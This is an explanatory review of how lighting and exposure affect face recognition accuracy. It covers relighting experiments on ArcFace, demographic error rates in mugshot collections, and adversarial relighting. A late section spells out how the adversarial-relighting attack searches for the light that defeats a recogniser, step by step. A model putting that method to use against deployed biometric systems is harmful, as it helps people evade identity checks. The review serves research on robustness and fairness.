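With 31,000 impostor pairs, an FMR of one in 10,000 means about three false matches. The threshold therefore depends on the few most similar impostor pairs, and the one-point difference between left and right means little. The gap between above and below is too large for this to explain. Varkarakis and colleagues also relit the impostor pairs and drew a separate ROC curve for each light, so each row has its own threshold. A gate with one fixed threshold would have different error rates.

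They repeated the test with four more lights, from the upper left, upper right, lower left and lower right. Light from below and from the two lower corners again did the most harm, and light from the two upper corners the least.

These rates exclude faces that the detector missed. Varkarakis and colleagues kept a portrait only if the detector found the face in the original and in every relit version, which reduced the 30,000 portraits to 28,222. Adding the four diagonal lights removed another 102 from the test set. The error rate of a working system should include these failures. If all 1,778 excluded portraits had failed under light from below, the accept rate there would fall from 72.5% to about 68%. The true correction is probably smaller, since Varkarakis and colleagues say that factors other than light also caused failures.

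### Why light from below hurts most

Varkarakis and colleagues point out that, to human eyes, light from above changes a face least and light from below distorts its features most. The recogniser probably has a similar bias because of the photographs it was trained on. The sun, the sky and ceiling lamps light most faces from above, so most photographs show a bright forehead and bridge of the nose, with dark eye sockets and a dark underside of the chin. A lamp at waist height reverses that pattern over the whole face, whereas a lamp at the side leaves about half of the face looking fairly normal. Zhang and colleagues, who searched for the most damaging light, also found recognition especially sensitive to light from below when they allowed large enough changes.

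But DPR may also do a worse job with light from below. Suppose the underside of a nose has a shading of 0.1 in the original photograph and should have 0.7 under the new lamp. The formula multiplies its brightness, along with any camera noise, by 7. If the program wrongly estimates the original shading as 0.15, it multiplies by 4.7 and that area comes out a third too dark. Light from above needs much smaller corrections because most portraits already have it. The order in the table could therefore come from a weakness in either the recogniser or the relighter.

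### Real lamps compared with DPR

Varkarakis and colleagues also tested ArcFace on two collections of real photographs, AR and Postech01. AR has 126 people under three kinds of lighting, and Postech01 has 103 people under four. ArcFace showed no measurable drop on either. They attribute this to the small number of people and the mild, controlled lighting. That may be right, but the result is equally consistent with DPR exaggerating the harm.

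In *Toward Robust Facial Authentication for Low-Power Edge-AI Consumer Devices*, Yao, Varkarakis and colleagues (2022) tested the same ArcFace model on Multi-PIE. They formed 10,059 genuine pairs of frontal photographs taken in ordinary room light, then replaced one photograph in each pair with one lit by a flash from the front, left, right or above. ArcFace accepted about 99% of genuine pairs under every flash.

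Yao and colleagues next relit the room-light photographs of the same people with DPR. Light from above barely lowered ArcFace's accept rate and light from the sides lowered it slightly, but light from below reduced it to just over 70%, close to the CelebA-HQ result. The relit pictures were dark and had visible flaws. When the researchers started from the brighter photographs with a frontal flash, the accept rate for light from below improved but remained lower than with real flashes. These pictures had more realistic lighting but blurred, smoothed faces.

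A direct comparison with real photographs suggests that the 85% on CelebA-HQ overstates how much an ordinary side lamp harms ArcFace. Light from below caused the largest loss in the table, but no such comparison exists for it because Yao and colleagues did not test a flash from that direction.

Multi-PIE is also an imperfect test. Yao and colleagues note that its laboratory had ceiling lights and walls that reflected the flash, so light reached the shaded side of each face. The DPR images had overexposed pixels and missing shadows. Yao and colleagues conclude that neither set represents truly directional light, and they treat the DPR results as the worst case. That worst-case claim is doubtful, because a real lamp below the face in a dark room would cast the shadows that DPR leaves out. Recordings by Meng and colleagues showed that harsh real light can make a match fail.

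A relighter can also alter the features that identify a person. *3DPR* (2025) measures how well two newer relighters preserve identity on a set of faces under ten lights. IC-Light, which uses a diffusion model (a type of image generator), scored 0.913, and 3DPR scored 0.943. IC-Light struggled most with lighting from a few strong lamps, where it had trouble reproducing highlights and cast shadows. DPR, which is older than both, was not in the comparison, but it probably does not preserve identity perfectly either. Relighting each portrait with its own original light would be a simple control, since any fall in the score would come from the processing alone. Neither Varkarakis and colleagues nor Yao and colleagues report this control.

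*POLAR* (2025) provides better test material. It is an open collection of portraits photographed with one lamp at a time, each at a known angle. Because light adds, a weighted sum of these photographs shows how the real face would look under almost any lighting, including its cast shadows and highlights. Running ArcFace on these sums would show how much of the 27.5% comes from the lighting and how much from DPR.

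### Retraining on relit portraits

Varkarakis and colleagues retrained the public ArcFace model on 19,570 portraits of about 4,000 people who were not in the test set. They included the original and four relit versions of each portrait, for a total of 97,850 images. They trained all layers for 40 epochs with the standard ArcFace margin. All versions of a portrait have the same identity label, so training moves the embedding of a face lit from below towards the same class centre as the original.

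After retraining, the network accepted more than 95% of genuine pairs under all eight lights, close to its rate on unaltered portraits. Under light from below, the FNMR fell from more than 25% to less than 5%. The retraining did not include the four diagonal lights, and Varkarakis and colleagues regard the good results under them as evidence that the network learned something general about light.

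The diagonal lights are a mild test, though. Light from separate sources adds, so a lamp at the upper left gives much the same shading as a mixture of one above and one on the left, and the network had trained on both of those positions. A harder test would have held out a whole range of light directions, for instance by training on light from above and the sides and testing on light from below.

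The larger weakness is that DPR made both the training and the test images, so the network may have learned to cope with changes in lighting, with DPR's blur and false highlights, or with both. Yao and colleagues repeated the retraining a year later and again tested it only on DPR images. Their real photographs left little room for improvement, since the original model already accepted about 99% of genuine pairs there. Without a comparison network retrained on only the 19,570 unaltered portraits, it is also unclear how much of the gain came from extra training on celebrity portraits of this type. Both papers report the retrained network's accuracy only on CelebA-HQ, so it could have become worse on other kinds of photograph.

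Others have found similar benefits with different relighting methods. Le and Kakadiaris (2019), in *Illumination-Invariant Face Recognition with Deep Relit Face Images*, estimated the shape, albedo and lighting of each training face and rendered it again under random lights, which cover more possibilities than four fixed directions. They report that training on these images made recognisers less sensitive to changes in lighting. *LEGAN* (2021) describes a network that changes the lighting and expression of a face. Adding its generated images to the training data improved face verification, although part of the gain may come from the changed expressions.

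### Correcting the light before recognition

The older alternative is illumination normalisation, which evens out the lighting in a photograph before it reaches the recogniser. *Facial Expression Recognition in the Deep Learning Era* (2026), a review of a related field, groups these methods into families. The simplest adjust the whole picture, for example by histogram equalisation, which spreads the pixel values over the full range from dark to light. A second family adjusts small regions separately, which adds contrast to a shaded cheek without washing out the lit one. Retinex methods try to split the image into reflectance and illumination and keep only the reflectance, which amounts to estimating the albedo.

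An image cannot be split exactly into albedo and light, since many combinations of the two give the same brightness. Normalisation can still help a great deal when a network was trained on few images with hard shadows, as it did for VGG-Face on Extended Yale B.

Recent work on normalisation often uses small tests. *Robust Single Sample Per Person Face Recognition with Probabilistic Illumination Enhancement* (Siddique, Venkat and colleagues, 2025) reports 96.17% accuracy on Extended Yale B with 20 people and 95.68% with 30. This is a much easier test than the one Varkarakis and colleagues used.

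Karamizadeh and Shojae Chaeikar (2026) combine both approaches in *Skin Classification for Face Recognition Based on Deep Learning*. They vary the brightness, contrast, gamma (a curve that lightens or darkens the mid-tones) and colour temperature of the training photographs. At recognition time, a small network with about 1.2 million parameters evens out the light on each new face, and another marks which pixels are skin. On their harder tests, they report gains such as a 2.6% higher accept rate at an FMR of one in 10,000. The relighting network alone added 4 to 6% to verification accuracy on their own lighting test set.

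The test set has 10,000 images. Half are photographs from standard benchmarks, and half are copies with altered gamma and contrast or with a gradient laid over them to imitate a lamp. The gradient ignores the shape of the face, so it brightens the nose and the cheek behind it equally, unlike a real side lamp. Some of the alterations were also used in training. Karamizadeh and Shojae Chaeikar say that whether the gains matter in real use still needs checking. Their relighting and skin-marking steps add about 10 milliseconds per face on a powerful graphics card, extra processing that Varkarakis and colleagues wanted to avoid on small devices.

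### Typical light and chosen light

Retraining on relit faces lowers the average error over the lights in the training set, but an attacker looks for the worst light for one particular face. Suppose the retrained ArcFace rejects 5% of genuine pairs under each of the eight lights. An attacker who can choose among the eight succeeds with 5% of pairs if the same pairs fail under every light, and with 40% if no pair fails under more than one. The published rates fit either case. A real attacker can also choose lights between and beyond these eight, and can search again after the defender retrains.

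The usual remedy is adversarial training, which puts the attacker's search inside the training. Ordinary training on relit faces looks for network weights that minimise

average over faces of (average over lights of the error)

while adversarial training minimises

average over faces of (largest error over the permitted lights)

The program searches for lighting that makes a face harder for the network to recognize, trains the network on the relit image, and then searches again against the updated network. This takes more computation. It protects only against lighting within the permitted range, and the protection is limited by how accurately the relighter imitates that lighting.

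The closest experiment used objects rather than faces. In *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2018) trained three groups of image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a standard set of small pictures in 100 categories. The first group trained only on those pictures, the second also on 100 computer-rendered images under random light, and the third also on 100 rendered under light chosen to cause errors. All three were about 77% accurate on the ordinary test pictures. The researchers then took 500 photographs of oranges in a laboratory while a projector cast different patterns of light on the fruit. On these, average accuracy was 4.6% for the first group, 40.4% for the second and 65.8% for the third.

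Training on chosen light therefore helped more than training on random light. The benefit also carried over from rendered images to real ones, and the face experiments have not shown such a carryover. But the test covered only oranges. Liu and colleagues also did not choose the projected patterns to defeat the retrained networks, so high accuracy under varied laboratory light does not prove that the networks would resist a new search for such patterns.

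The corresponding experiment seems to be missing for faces. Varkarakis and colleagues and Yao and colleagues retrained ArcFace but never attacked it, while Zhang and colleagues attacked recognisers but did not retrain them. The missing experiment would retrain a recogniser on random and on adversarially chosen lighting, run a new attack against each version, and test the resulting lighting on real faces as well as computed images. Without the tests on real faces, a network that had only adapted to the relighter would appear robust.

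## Dark and overexposed mugshots

Relit portraits change the direction of the light, but in many ordinary photographs the whole face is too dark or too bright. Wu, Albiero and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in police mugshots in *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics*. In one example, well-exposed photographs of two different people have a similarity score of 0.0050. Underexposed photographs of the same two people score 0.3389, which a system with a threshold of 0.3 would accept as a match.

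The laboratory collections PIE and Multi-PIE were of little use here because they vary the position of the lamp, not the general level of light. Web photographs were also unsuitable because nobody knows which ones have been brightened in editing. Wu and colleagues therefore used MORPH, a collection of mugshots from public records in which people face the camera with a neutral expression, against a plain grey background and under fairly constant indoor light. Their version has 127,319 images of about 26,400 people: 56,245 of African-American men, 24,857 of African-American women, 35,276 of Caucasian men and 10,941 of Caucasian women.

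### Measuring exposure on the skin

Hair, beards and background distort a simple average of a picture's brightness, so Wu and colleagues used a network that labels the parts of a face to keep only the skin. They left out the nose, which often has highlights, and everything below it, where men may have beards. Face skin brightness is the average grey level of the remaining skin, from 0 for black to 255 for white. It averages 138.7 for African-American men, 143.5 for African-American women, 188.3 for Caucasian men and 191.4 for Caucasian women.

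They then sorted all the photographs into five classes by brightness. The darkest 5% are "strongly underexposed", the next 10% "underexposed", the middle 70% "middle-exposed", the next 10% "overexposed" and the brightest 5% "strongly overexposed". The same limits apply to everyone, so the demographic groups are spread very unevenly across the classes. Both photographs are strongly underexposed in 10.9 million impostor pairs of African-American men, compared with 1,650 pairs of Caucasian men.

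This measure cannot separate albedo from light, so "underexposed" means only that the skin looks dark in the picture. The lighting in MORPH does vary, however. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023), a review from the same research groups, describes an African-American subject with 150 photographs. A program that rates skin tone on a six-step scale put most of the originals in the three lightest steps because of highlights on the forehead, nose and cheeks. After the colours were corrected using the grey background as a reference, most ratings lay between the third and fifth steps.

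Wu and colleagues compared the photographs using ArcFace and a commercial matcher that they cannot name under its licence. For each matcher, they chose the threshold that gives Caucasian men an FMR of one in 10,000 and applied it to all four groups. Real systems also usually apply one threshold to everyone, and a shared threshold makes any difference between groups visible.

### Two badly exposed photographs

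Wu and colleagues give FMRs in percent. Their ArcFace results are shown below as one false match in N impostor pairs, with a dash for classes with fewer than a million pairs.

| Exposure of the two photographs | Caucasian men | Caucasian women | African-American men | African-American women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both strongly underexposed | – | – | 1 in 2,200 | 1 in 190 |
| Both underexposed | – | – | 1 in 2,300 | 1 in 210 |
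| Both middle | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 310 |
| Both overexposed | 1 in 8,300 | 1 in 1,800 | 1 in 1,100 | – |
| Both strongly overexposed | 1 in 3,900 | 1 in 990 | – | – |
| One underexposed, one overexposed | 1 in 19,200 | – | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 730 |

For Caucasian men, ArcFace's false match rate (FMR) rises from 0.0096% at middle exposure to 0.0255% when both photographs are strongly overexposed, a factor of 2.7. The commercial matcher's FMR rises by a factor of 1.7. The factors for Caucasian women are almost the same. Strong underexposure has a smaller effect. It raises the FMR for African-American men by 24% over middle exposure with ArcFace and by 50% with the commercial matcher. For African-American women, the increases are 59% and 8%, respectively.

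These differences matter most in searches. If an officer compares a photograph with those of 10,000 strangers, all Caucasian men, ArcFace produces about one false match at middle exposure and between two and three when all the photographs are strongly overexposed. For African-American women, the same search produces about 33 false matches at middle exposure and 52 when all the photographs are strongly underexposed.

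The large pair counts overstate the evidence. The 10.5 million pairs of strongly overexposed Caucasian men come from only about 4,600 photographs, so one odd photograph affects thousands of comparisons. The pattern is still credible because it recurs in both matchers and in all four groups. The only sizeable exception is ArcFace's FMR for overexposed African-American women, which is slightly lower than at middle exposure and is based on 582,234 pairs.

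### One dark photograph and one bright one

The false match rate (FMR) instead falls when the two photographs differ strongly in brightness. If one is underexposed and the other overexposed, ArcFace's FMR for Caucasian men falls by almost half and the commercial matcher's falls by 80%. For African-American men, the FMR of both matchers falls by more than half.

Accuracy does not improve, because the scores of genuine pairs fall even further. If a man's first mugshot is dark and his second is overexposed, the matcher gives the pair a lower score, and a fixed threshold rejects him more often. Wu and colleagues show this drop as shifted score curves, mainly for African-American men, who have the most photographs across the whole range of brightness. They do not report an FNMR for each class, so the increase in wrong rejections remains unknown.

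Together, the two effects suggest that embeddings partly encode brightness. If so, two dark photographs of different people would have more similar embeddings, and a dark and a bright photograph of the same person would have less similar ones. This could explain part of the rise in false matches among dark pairs. The middle class covers 70% of all photographs, so its pairs can differ in brightness much more than pairs from the narrow classes at either end, which alone might make its FMR a little lower. Wu and colleagues favour another explanation, that bad exposure destroys the detail that distinguishes faces.

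### Why lost detail makes strangers look alike

To measure that detail they propose a brightness information metric:

BIM = sum over all brightness levels of |B − average B| × P(B)

B is a brightness level and P(B) is the share of skin pixels at that level. BIM is the average distance between the brightness of the skin pixels and their mean brightness. A face with the same grey everywhere has a BIM of 0.

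Suppose five patches of skin represent a face, and two people differ only in the last three. Multiplying the light on both faces by 1.6 or 0.4 has the following effect.

| | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Patch 4 | Patch 5 | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A, good exposure | 120 | 150 | 180 | 210 | 240 | 36 |
| Person B, good exposure | 120 | 150 | 210 | 240 | 180 | 36 |
| Person A, 1.6 times the light | 192 | 240 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 19 |
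| Person B, 1.6 times the light | 192 | 240 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 19 |
| Person A, 0.4 times the light | 48 | 60 | 72 | 84 | 96 | 14 |
| Person B, 0.4 times the light | 48 | 60 | 84 | 96 | 72 | 14 |

With good exposure, the two faces differ by 24 levels on average. With too much light, all three distinguishing patches clip at 255 and the faces become identical. With too little light, they differ by only about 10 levels. The example is contrived so that overexposure erases every difference. In real photographs it erases some of them, and the matcher has to rely on the remaining features, which strangers share more often.

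The measured averages follow the same pattern. At middle exposure, the average BIM is between 34.5 and 36.0 in all four groups. It falls to between 25 and 27 for strongly overexposed faces and to between 23 and 25 for strongly underexposed ones.

The metric works for mugshots because their lighting is fairly even. If a side lamp left half a face at brightness 40 and the other half at 220, the BIM would be 90, far higher than for any well-lit face, although half the features would be in deep shadow. The BIM also does not account for where on the face the bright and dark pixels lie. A high BIM is therefore good evidence of usable detail only when the lighting is known to be even.

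### The best range of brightness

Wu and colleagues next looked for the brightness at which ArcFace works best. They slid a window 40 levels wide across the middle class and calculated the BIM and the d-prime between genuine and impostor scores at each position. Both were generally highest in the windows from 160 to 200 and 165 to 205, so they recommend a range of 160 to 205. The brightness of the photographs in the collection runs from about 50 to 250.

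About 62% of images of Caucasian men and 59% of images of Caucasian women fall in this range, compared with only 24% for African-American men and 28% for African-American women. Wu and colleagues advise operators to adjust the lamps for each person until the skin reaches this range, much as iris scanners already control their own lighting and check each image on the spot.

D-prime changes little near its peak. For Caucasian men it is 9.15 in the window from 145 to 185, 9.20 at its peak and 8.97 in the window from 180 to 220. For African-American women it is still rising in the last window, where it reaches 8.51. Avoiding the extremes seems to matter more than hitting 160 exactly.

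Setting a target brightness for skin also requires deciding what counts as correct exposure. *Demographic Variability in Face Image Quality Measures* (2025) found that two standard quality measures, average luminance and dynamic range, fall as skin gets darker. *Eye Sclera for Fair Face Image Quality Assessment* (2025) proposes measuring exposure on the white of the eye instead, so that skin tone doesn't affect the result. A dark-skinned face in good light needs no correction by that measure, but it may still need more light to reach the target of Wu and colleagues, which is the brightness at which ArcFace separates people best.

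### How much of the gap between groups exposure explains

Exposure and error rates both differ between the groups, so exposure might explain some of the difference in error rates. We can check this using the table of false matches. At middle exposure, where lighting should do the least harm, the rates are as follows.

| Group, both photographs middle-exposed | ArcFace | Commercial matcher |
|---|---|---|
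| Caucasian men | 1 in 10,400 | 1 in 10,400 |
| Caucasian women | 1 in 2,800 | 1 in 1,900 |
| African-American men | 1 in 2,700 | 1 in 29,400 |
| African-American women | 1 in 310 | 1 in 3,800 |

Even at middle exposure, ArcFace's FMR for African-American women is 34 times its rate for Caucasian men. Wu and colleagues also give the number of pairs in each class, and pooling all the listed classes gives an FMR of 0.327% for African-American women, the same as at middle exposure, and 0.036% for African-American men, compared with 0.037% at middle exposure. Leaving out the badly exposed photographs therefore does not narrow ArcFace's gap in false matches.

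Both photographs fall into the two dark classes in only 4% of the African-American women's pairs, so a 50% higher false match rate there adds little to the total. Pairs of unequal brightness, which produce fewer false matches, cancel that increase. The middle brightness class is broad, and African-American faces may still be darker within it, but the average BIM in that class is 34.5 for African-American women and 34.7 for Caucasian men. These averages should differ if missing detail caused the gap.

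Wu and colleagues conclude that part of the accuracy gap between the groups comes from image quality. Their own counts do not support this for ArcFace's false matches. It may still hold for false non-matches, and for an agency whose photographs are much darker than those in MORPH.

The commercial matcher's FMR follows a different order across groups, lowest for African-American men, at about a third of the rate for Caucasian men, and highest for Caucasian women. Wu and colleagues offer no explanation, because the maker does not disclose the training data. They also note that d-prime is not meaningful for this matcher, because it returns a score of exactly 0 for 58% to 80% of impostor pairs and exactly 1 for at least 98% of genuine pairs. Both matchers make more false matches when two photographs share a bad exposure, but the groups with the highest FMR differ between them, which suggests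 that this difference comes mainly from training or design.

At middle exposure, ArcFace's d-prime is highest for African-American men, at 9.9, compared with 8.9 for Caucasian men. By that measure it tells African-American men apart best, but at the shared threshold it falsely matches them four times as often as it does Caucasian men. This is probably because African-American men's scores are higher overall, so a threshold chosen for Caucasian men is too lenient for them. A separate threshold for each group would hide the difference but would require the system to know each person's group.

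Earlier work had tested whether dark skin itself causes false matches. According to the 2023 review, Krishnapriya and colleagues took impostor pairs of African-American men from the middle of the ArcFace score range, where no false matches occur, and from just above the threshold for an FMR of one in 10,000. If dark skin drove the errors, the pairs above the threshold should contain darker faces. Human raters found almost the same mixture of skin tones in both samples, and a repeat with colour-corrected photographs gave the same result.

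This fits the mugshot results better than it first appears to. The counts of Wu and colleagues imply that pairs in which both photographs are dark make up about 6% of all impostor pairs of African-American men and about 8% of the false matches. That difference is too small for such a comparison to reveal.

The review also covers other suspected causes, mainly for the gap between men and women. Neither matching faces on width, height or proportions nor training on equal numbers of men and women changed the gap. Some hairstyles cover the ears and cheeks, and choosing photographs with equal amounts of visible face to compensate brought the FNMR of African-American and Caucasian women level with men's or slightly below it. The FMR stayed higher for women because ArcFace places different women closer together than different men.

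### Choosing pairs with similar light

In a follow-up, *Lights, Camera, Matching*, Pangelinan, Bezold and colleagues (2025) compared 33,470 genuine pairs of Caucasian women with 82,572 of African-American women from the same collection, using a newer version of ArcFace. The average genuine score is about 0.72 for Caucasian women and 0.76 for African-American women, so this time a shared threshold wrongly rejects Caucasian women more often. The d-prime between the two sets of scores is about 0.52, and it would be 0 if their averages were equal.

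Pangelinan and colleagues tried three ways of selecting pairs so that the light was comparable in the two groups.

| How they selected the pairs | Pairs per group | Change in the gap (d-prime) |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest difference in brightness between the two photographs | 10,000 | −24.2% |
| The same, stricter | 1,000 | −46.8% |
| At least one photograph with a many-peaked brightness histogram, none with a single peak | 3,000 | −57.6% |
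| Brightness histograms that closely match those of a pair from the other group | 1,000 | −30.6% |

A brightness histogram counts the skin pixels at each brightness level. When the histogram for a Caucasian woman's photograph has a single peak, the peak is usually between 240 and 255, which is nearly white. In 40% of these single-peaked photographs, at least a quarter of the skin is that bright. In photographs of African-American women, a single peak can also lie between 30 and 90. The gap is 15.6% wider for pairs in which both photographs have a single peak. Overexposure is therefore a plausible reason why two photographs of the same Caucasian woman get lower scores. The average score rose for both groups in every selection in the table, and it rose more for Caucasian women.

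The 57.6% figure comes from a selected subset, though, and selecting pairs gives weaker evidence than changing the light would. The 3,000 pairs of Caucasian women are 9% of those available, and they may differ from the rest in more than brightness. Two mugshots with nearly the same light are more likely to come from the same police station and the same year, in which case the woman has aged less between them and may still have the same haircut. Any of these would raise her score even if light had no effect.

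Age is a serious rival explanation. *On Pairwise Quantile Regression* (2026) modelled 125,052 genuine and 1,149,498 impostor pairs to predict extreme scores, such as the score that only 5% of genuine pairs fall below, from properties of the photographs including exposure, resolution, hair and estimated age. Age difference and overall image quality were the strongest predictors of low genuine scores. Poor quality also raised the highest impostor scores, in agreement with the mugshot study, but this effect was reported for a combined quality score, not exposure alone.

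Pangelinan and colleagues selected histograms using the same data on which they tested the selection. They first measured the gap for every combination of histogram types, found it smaller where no photograph had a single peak, and then built their subsets from those combinations. Some of the 57.6% may therefore be due to chance and not recur in a new set of photographs. In the first method, the reduction in the gap grows from 24.2% to 46.8% as the average difference in brightness shrinks from 5.0 levels to 0.5. Few people could see a change of that size on a scale of 255, and more than half of the extra reduction came from a fall in the African-American women's scores. With the third method, closer matching did not steadily shrink the gap, which fell by 32.7% with 4,000 pairs, 26.8% with 2,000 and 30.6% with 1,000.

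### Changing only the light

An experiment avoids these problems by changing one thing in the picture and keeping the rest fixed. Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan (2023) make this argument for synthetic faces in *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition*. In real datasets, lighting, age and pose can all differ between groups, so a difference in accuracy may come from the dataset rather than the recogniser. *GANDiff FR* (2025) raises the same objection.

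Liang and colleagues generated 600 faces, each intended to look like a man or woman who was White, Black or East Asian, and relit each one from four directions with the same program that Varkarakis and colleagues used. Human raters judged whether two pictures showed the same person. The accuracy of three public recognisers under changed light was fairly consistent across the groups, although one of them, an ArcFace model, was clearly less accurate for Black and East Asian women. Pose and expression affected the scores more than light did. The study changed the light's direction but kept it at one moderate strength, so it did not test exposure.

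Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, edited the brightness, contrast, blur, pose and resolution of artificial faces one at a time, then used ArcFace to search for each edited face in a gallery of 167 unedited ones. Their contrast setting multiplies every pixel by a factor between 0.25 and 4 and clips the result at 255, much as a wrong exposure does.

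False matches were most frequent near the original image quality and became rarer as the pictures got worse, though Cuellar and colleagues also warn of many false matches at low contrast and high brightness. Missed matches rose with every kind of degradation, much more with blur and low resolution than with changes in brightness or contrast. False matches were most common for Black women and usually rarest for White men, and that gap shrank as the degradation increased.

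The fall in false matches is consistent with the mugshot results. Cuellar and colleagues edited only the search photograph and compared it with clean ones in the gallery, and Wu and colleagues also found fewer false matches when the two photographs differed in brightness. Liang and colleagues likewise paired each altered face with an unaltered one. The evidence that false matches rise when both photographs are badly exposed therefore still comes from the mugshots, where nobody controlled the exposure.

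The artificial test probably also produced too few missed matches, because each genuine pair consisted of a picture and an edited copy of it, with the same expression, hair and age, whereas two real mugshots of one person may be taken years apart. The group results need similar care, because only about 5% of the generated faces were Black, and a generator that has seen few such faces may make them look more alike than real ones do.

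## Adversarial relighting: how the attack chooses the light

Adversarial relighting starts from an ordinary photograph and searches for the light that makes a recogniser least able to match the face. Zhang and colleagues first described the method under that name in 2021 and published it in a journal in 2024. They built two versions. The iterative attack adjusts the light in small steps for each photograph. The one-pass attack trains a neural network to predict a damaging light directly. Both alter the digital image and need full access to a recogniser while they learn which light impairs matching.

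### Cancelling the albedo

The iterative attack relights a photograph with the same ratio that produced DPR's training images. A photograph I is the albedo R times the shading f(N, L), where N stands for the surface normals and L for the lighting. Under another light L′, the same face gives R × f(N, L′). Dividing the new image by the old one cancels R at every pixel, so

I′ = I × f(N, L′) / f(N, L)

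*The Quotient Image* (Shashua and Riklin-Raviv, 2001) introduced the idea of dividing face images to remove an unknown. Its quotient is the ratio of two people's albedos, so the light cancels rather than the albedo. Suppose two people have the same face shape but albedos of 0.6 and 0.5 at one point on the cheek. A lamp that gives that point a shading of 0.7 produces brightnesses of 0.42 and 0.35, and a lamp that gives it 0.35 produces 0.21 and 0.175. Dividing the second person's brightness by the first's gives 0.83 under both lamps.

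Shashua and Riklin-Raviv relight one person's photograph using three photographs of another person, taken under three different lamps. They mix the three until the mixture imitates the light in the first person's photograph, then divide that photograph by the mixture to get the quotient. Multiplying the quotient by any other mixture shows the first person under a new light.

Shashua and Riklin-Raviv invented the method partly to make recognition more reliable. In a test on 200 faces under nine lights each, matching the quotients misidentified 6 of 1,800 images when the lighting of the stored photographs varied at random, while plain correlation of the images misidentified 565. This is compatible with the proof that no function of an image can be unaffected by lighting and still tell matte objects apart, because the proof covers matte objects of every shape, while the method assumes that all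 faces have the same shape. They found that small departures from this assumption do little harm, but glasses, moustaches and strong expressions can spoil the result.

*Face Relighting with Radiance Environment Maps* (Wen, Liu and Huang, 2002) came closer to the attack's formula. It needs only one photograph and divides one shading of the face by another. The method aligns a generic 3D head with the photograph and finds the nine spherical harmonic coefficients that best explain its brightness. This works only if slow changes of brightness across the face come from the light and fine detail comes from the skin. On one measured face, the slowly varying parts of the albedo were less than 6% of its average, which supports the assumption. A dark beard would break it, because a face with a darker lower half looks much like a face lit from above.

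### Where the division fails

Dividing by the old shading amplifies errors at points that were almost unlit. A point with an albedo of 0.6 and an old shading of 0.02 has a brightness of 0.012, which an ordinary photograph stores as level 3 out of 255. If the new shading is 0.5, the formula multiplies this by 25 and gives level 75, close to the correct 77. But if camera noise had changed the 3 to a 2 or a 4, the result would be 50 or 100. At a well-lit point with an old shading of 0.4, the formula multiplies by only 1.25, so an error of one level stays about the same size.

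At a shading of exactly 0, the point is black whatever its albedo, so the albedo can't be recovered from the photograph. The nine-number description of light can also produce slightly negative shading. For the cheek turned away from the far-left lamp in the earlier example, it gave about −0.025. Raising that cheek to a shading of 0.5 would mean multiplying its brightness by −20, which makes no sense because brightness can't be negative.

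Clipped pixels cause the opposite error and come out too dark. If a spot on the forehead should have been 300 but the sensor recorded 255, halving the light gives 128 instead of 150. Cameras also store brightness on a curve rather than in proportion to the light, so halving a typical stored value cuts the light it represents to about a fifth. Wen and colleagues convert the pixels back to a proportional scale before relighting. They also look for pixels that do not fit the Lambertian model and fill them in with texture copied from other parts of the face. *Face Relighting from a Single Image under Arbitrary Unknown Lighting Conditions* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2009) handles extreme light by splitting the face into small regions, estimating the light in each, and requiring the skin estimates for neighbouring regions to be consistent.

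Zhang and colleagues describe no such repair. It matters less for their attack than for other uses of relighting, because the attack usually moves from good light to bad, so the old shading in the denominator is well above zero over most of the face. False detail is most likely in the eye sockets, in the nostrils and under the chin.

### The search

The iterative attack looks for a light L′ that minimises

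similarity( embedding of I × f(N, L′) / f(N, L), embedding of I )

while each of the nine numbers in L′ stays within ε of its value in the original light L. The similarity is the usual cosine. ε (epsilon) sets how far the light may move, and Zhang and colleagues try values from 0.1 to 0.8.

The program takes ten steps. At each one it calculates, for every lighting number, whether a small increase would raise or lower the similarity. It then moves the number by ε/10 in whichever direction lowers it:

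new number = old number − (ε/10) × sign of the gradient

With ε = 0.2, every number goes up or down by 0.02 at each step. After ten steps, none can have moved by more than 0.2, so the limit holds without a separate check. A number whose gradient never changes sign ends exactly at the limit. If all nine do so, the search ends at one of the 2⁹ = 512 corners of the permitted region.

The attack starts at L′ = L, where the relit image is identical to the original and the similarity is 1, the maximum. Every gradient is therefore 0, and the rule gives no direction to move in. Implementations of similar attacks often start from a small random shift, but Zhang and colleagues do not mention one. In practice, rounding errors would probably make the computed gradients slightly different from 0. Because the rule keeps only the sign of each gradient, the first step would then be full-sized and more or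 less random in direction.

Because the attack compares the relit image with its own original, the attacker also needs only one photograph of the person. The attack is a form of dodging, with the objective of moving the embedding away from the person's original one in any direction. Impersonation would require an objective that raises the similarity to a chosen stranger. Light alone would rarely be enough for that, since it cannot move the eyes or reshape the jaw. A relit face's embedding might still end up close to a stranger's by accident, particularly in a search of a large database.

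### From the score back to the light

The gradients come from the chain rule of calculus, applied backwards through the calculation. The program first works out how the score changes with each of the embedding's numbers. Going back through the network, it gets the effect on the score of each of the crop's 37,632 pixel values. The last step turns these into nine:

effect of light number k = sum over pixels of (effect of the pixel on the score) × (effect of light number k on the pixel)

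The final factor is simple because shading is a weighted sum of nine fixed patterns. Increasing number k by one changes a pixel by I / f(N, L) times the value of pattern k for that pixel's surface normal. The relit photograph is therefore a weighted sum of nine fixed images, and the iterative attack needs no neural network to render it.

Liu and colleagues used the same chain in 2018 to find lights that fooled image classifiers. Under one light, a classifier labelled a computer-rendered T-shirt a miniskirt, with 28% confidence in miniskirt and 21% in T-shirt. They used complete three-dimensional models with known surface colours, whereas the quotient makes a similar search possible from one photograph of a face.

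A toy case with two lighting numbers shows one full step. Suppose a face consists of two cheeks. The number *a* is light that reaches both equally, and *b* is extra light from the left, so the left cheek has a shading of *a* + *b* and the right cheek *a* − *b*. In the original photograph, *a* is 0.60, *b* is 0, and both cheeks have a brightness of 0.30. The toy recogniser's embedding has two numbers, the sum of the two brightnesses and four times their difference, which makes it rather sensitive to uneven light. With ε = 0.2, each step is 0.02. The program first shifts *b* to 0.02 because the starting point is flat.

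| | Original | After the shift | After one step | Corner of the permitted region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even light *a* | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
| Light from the left *b* | 0 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
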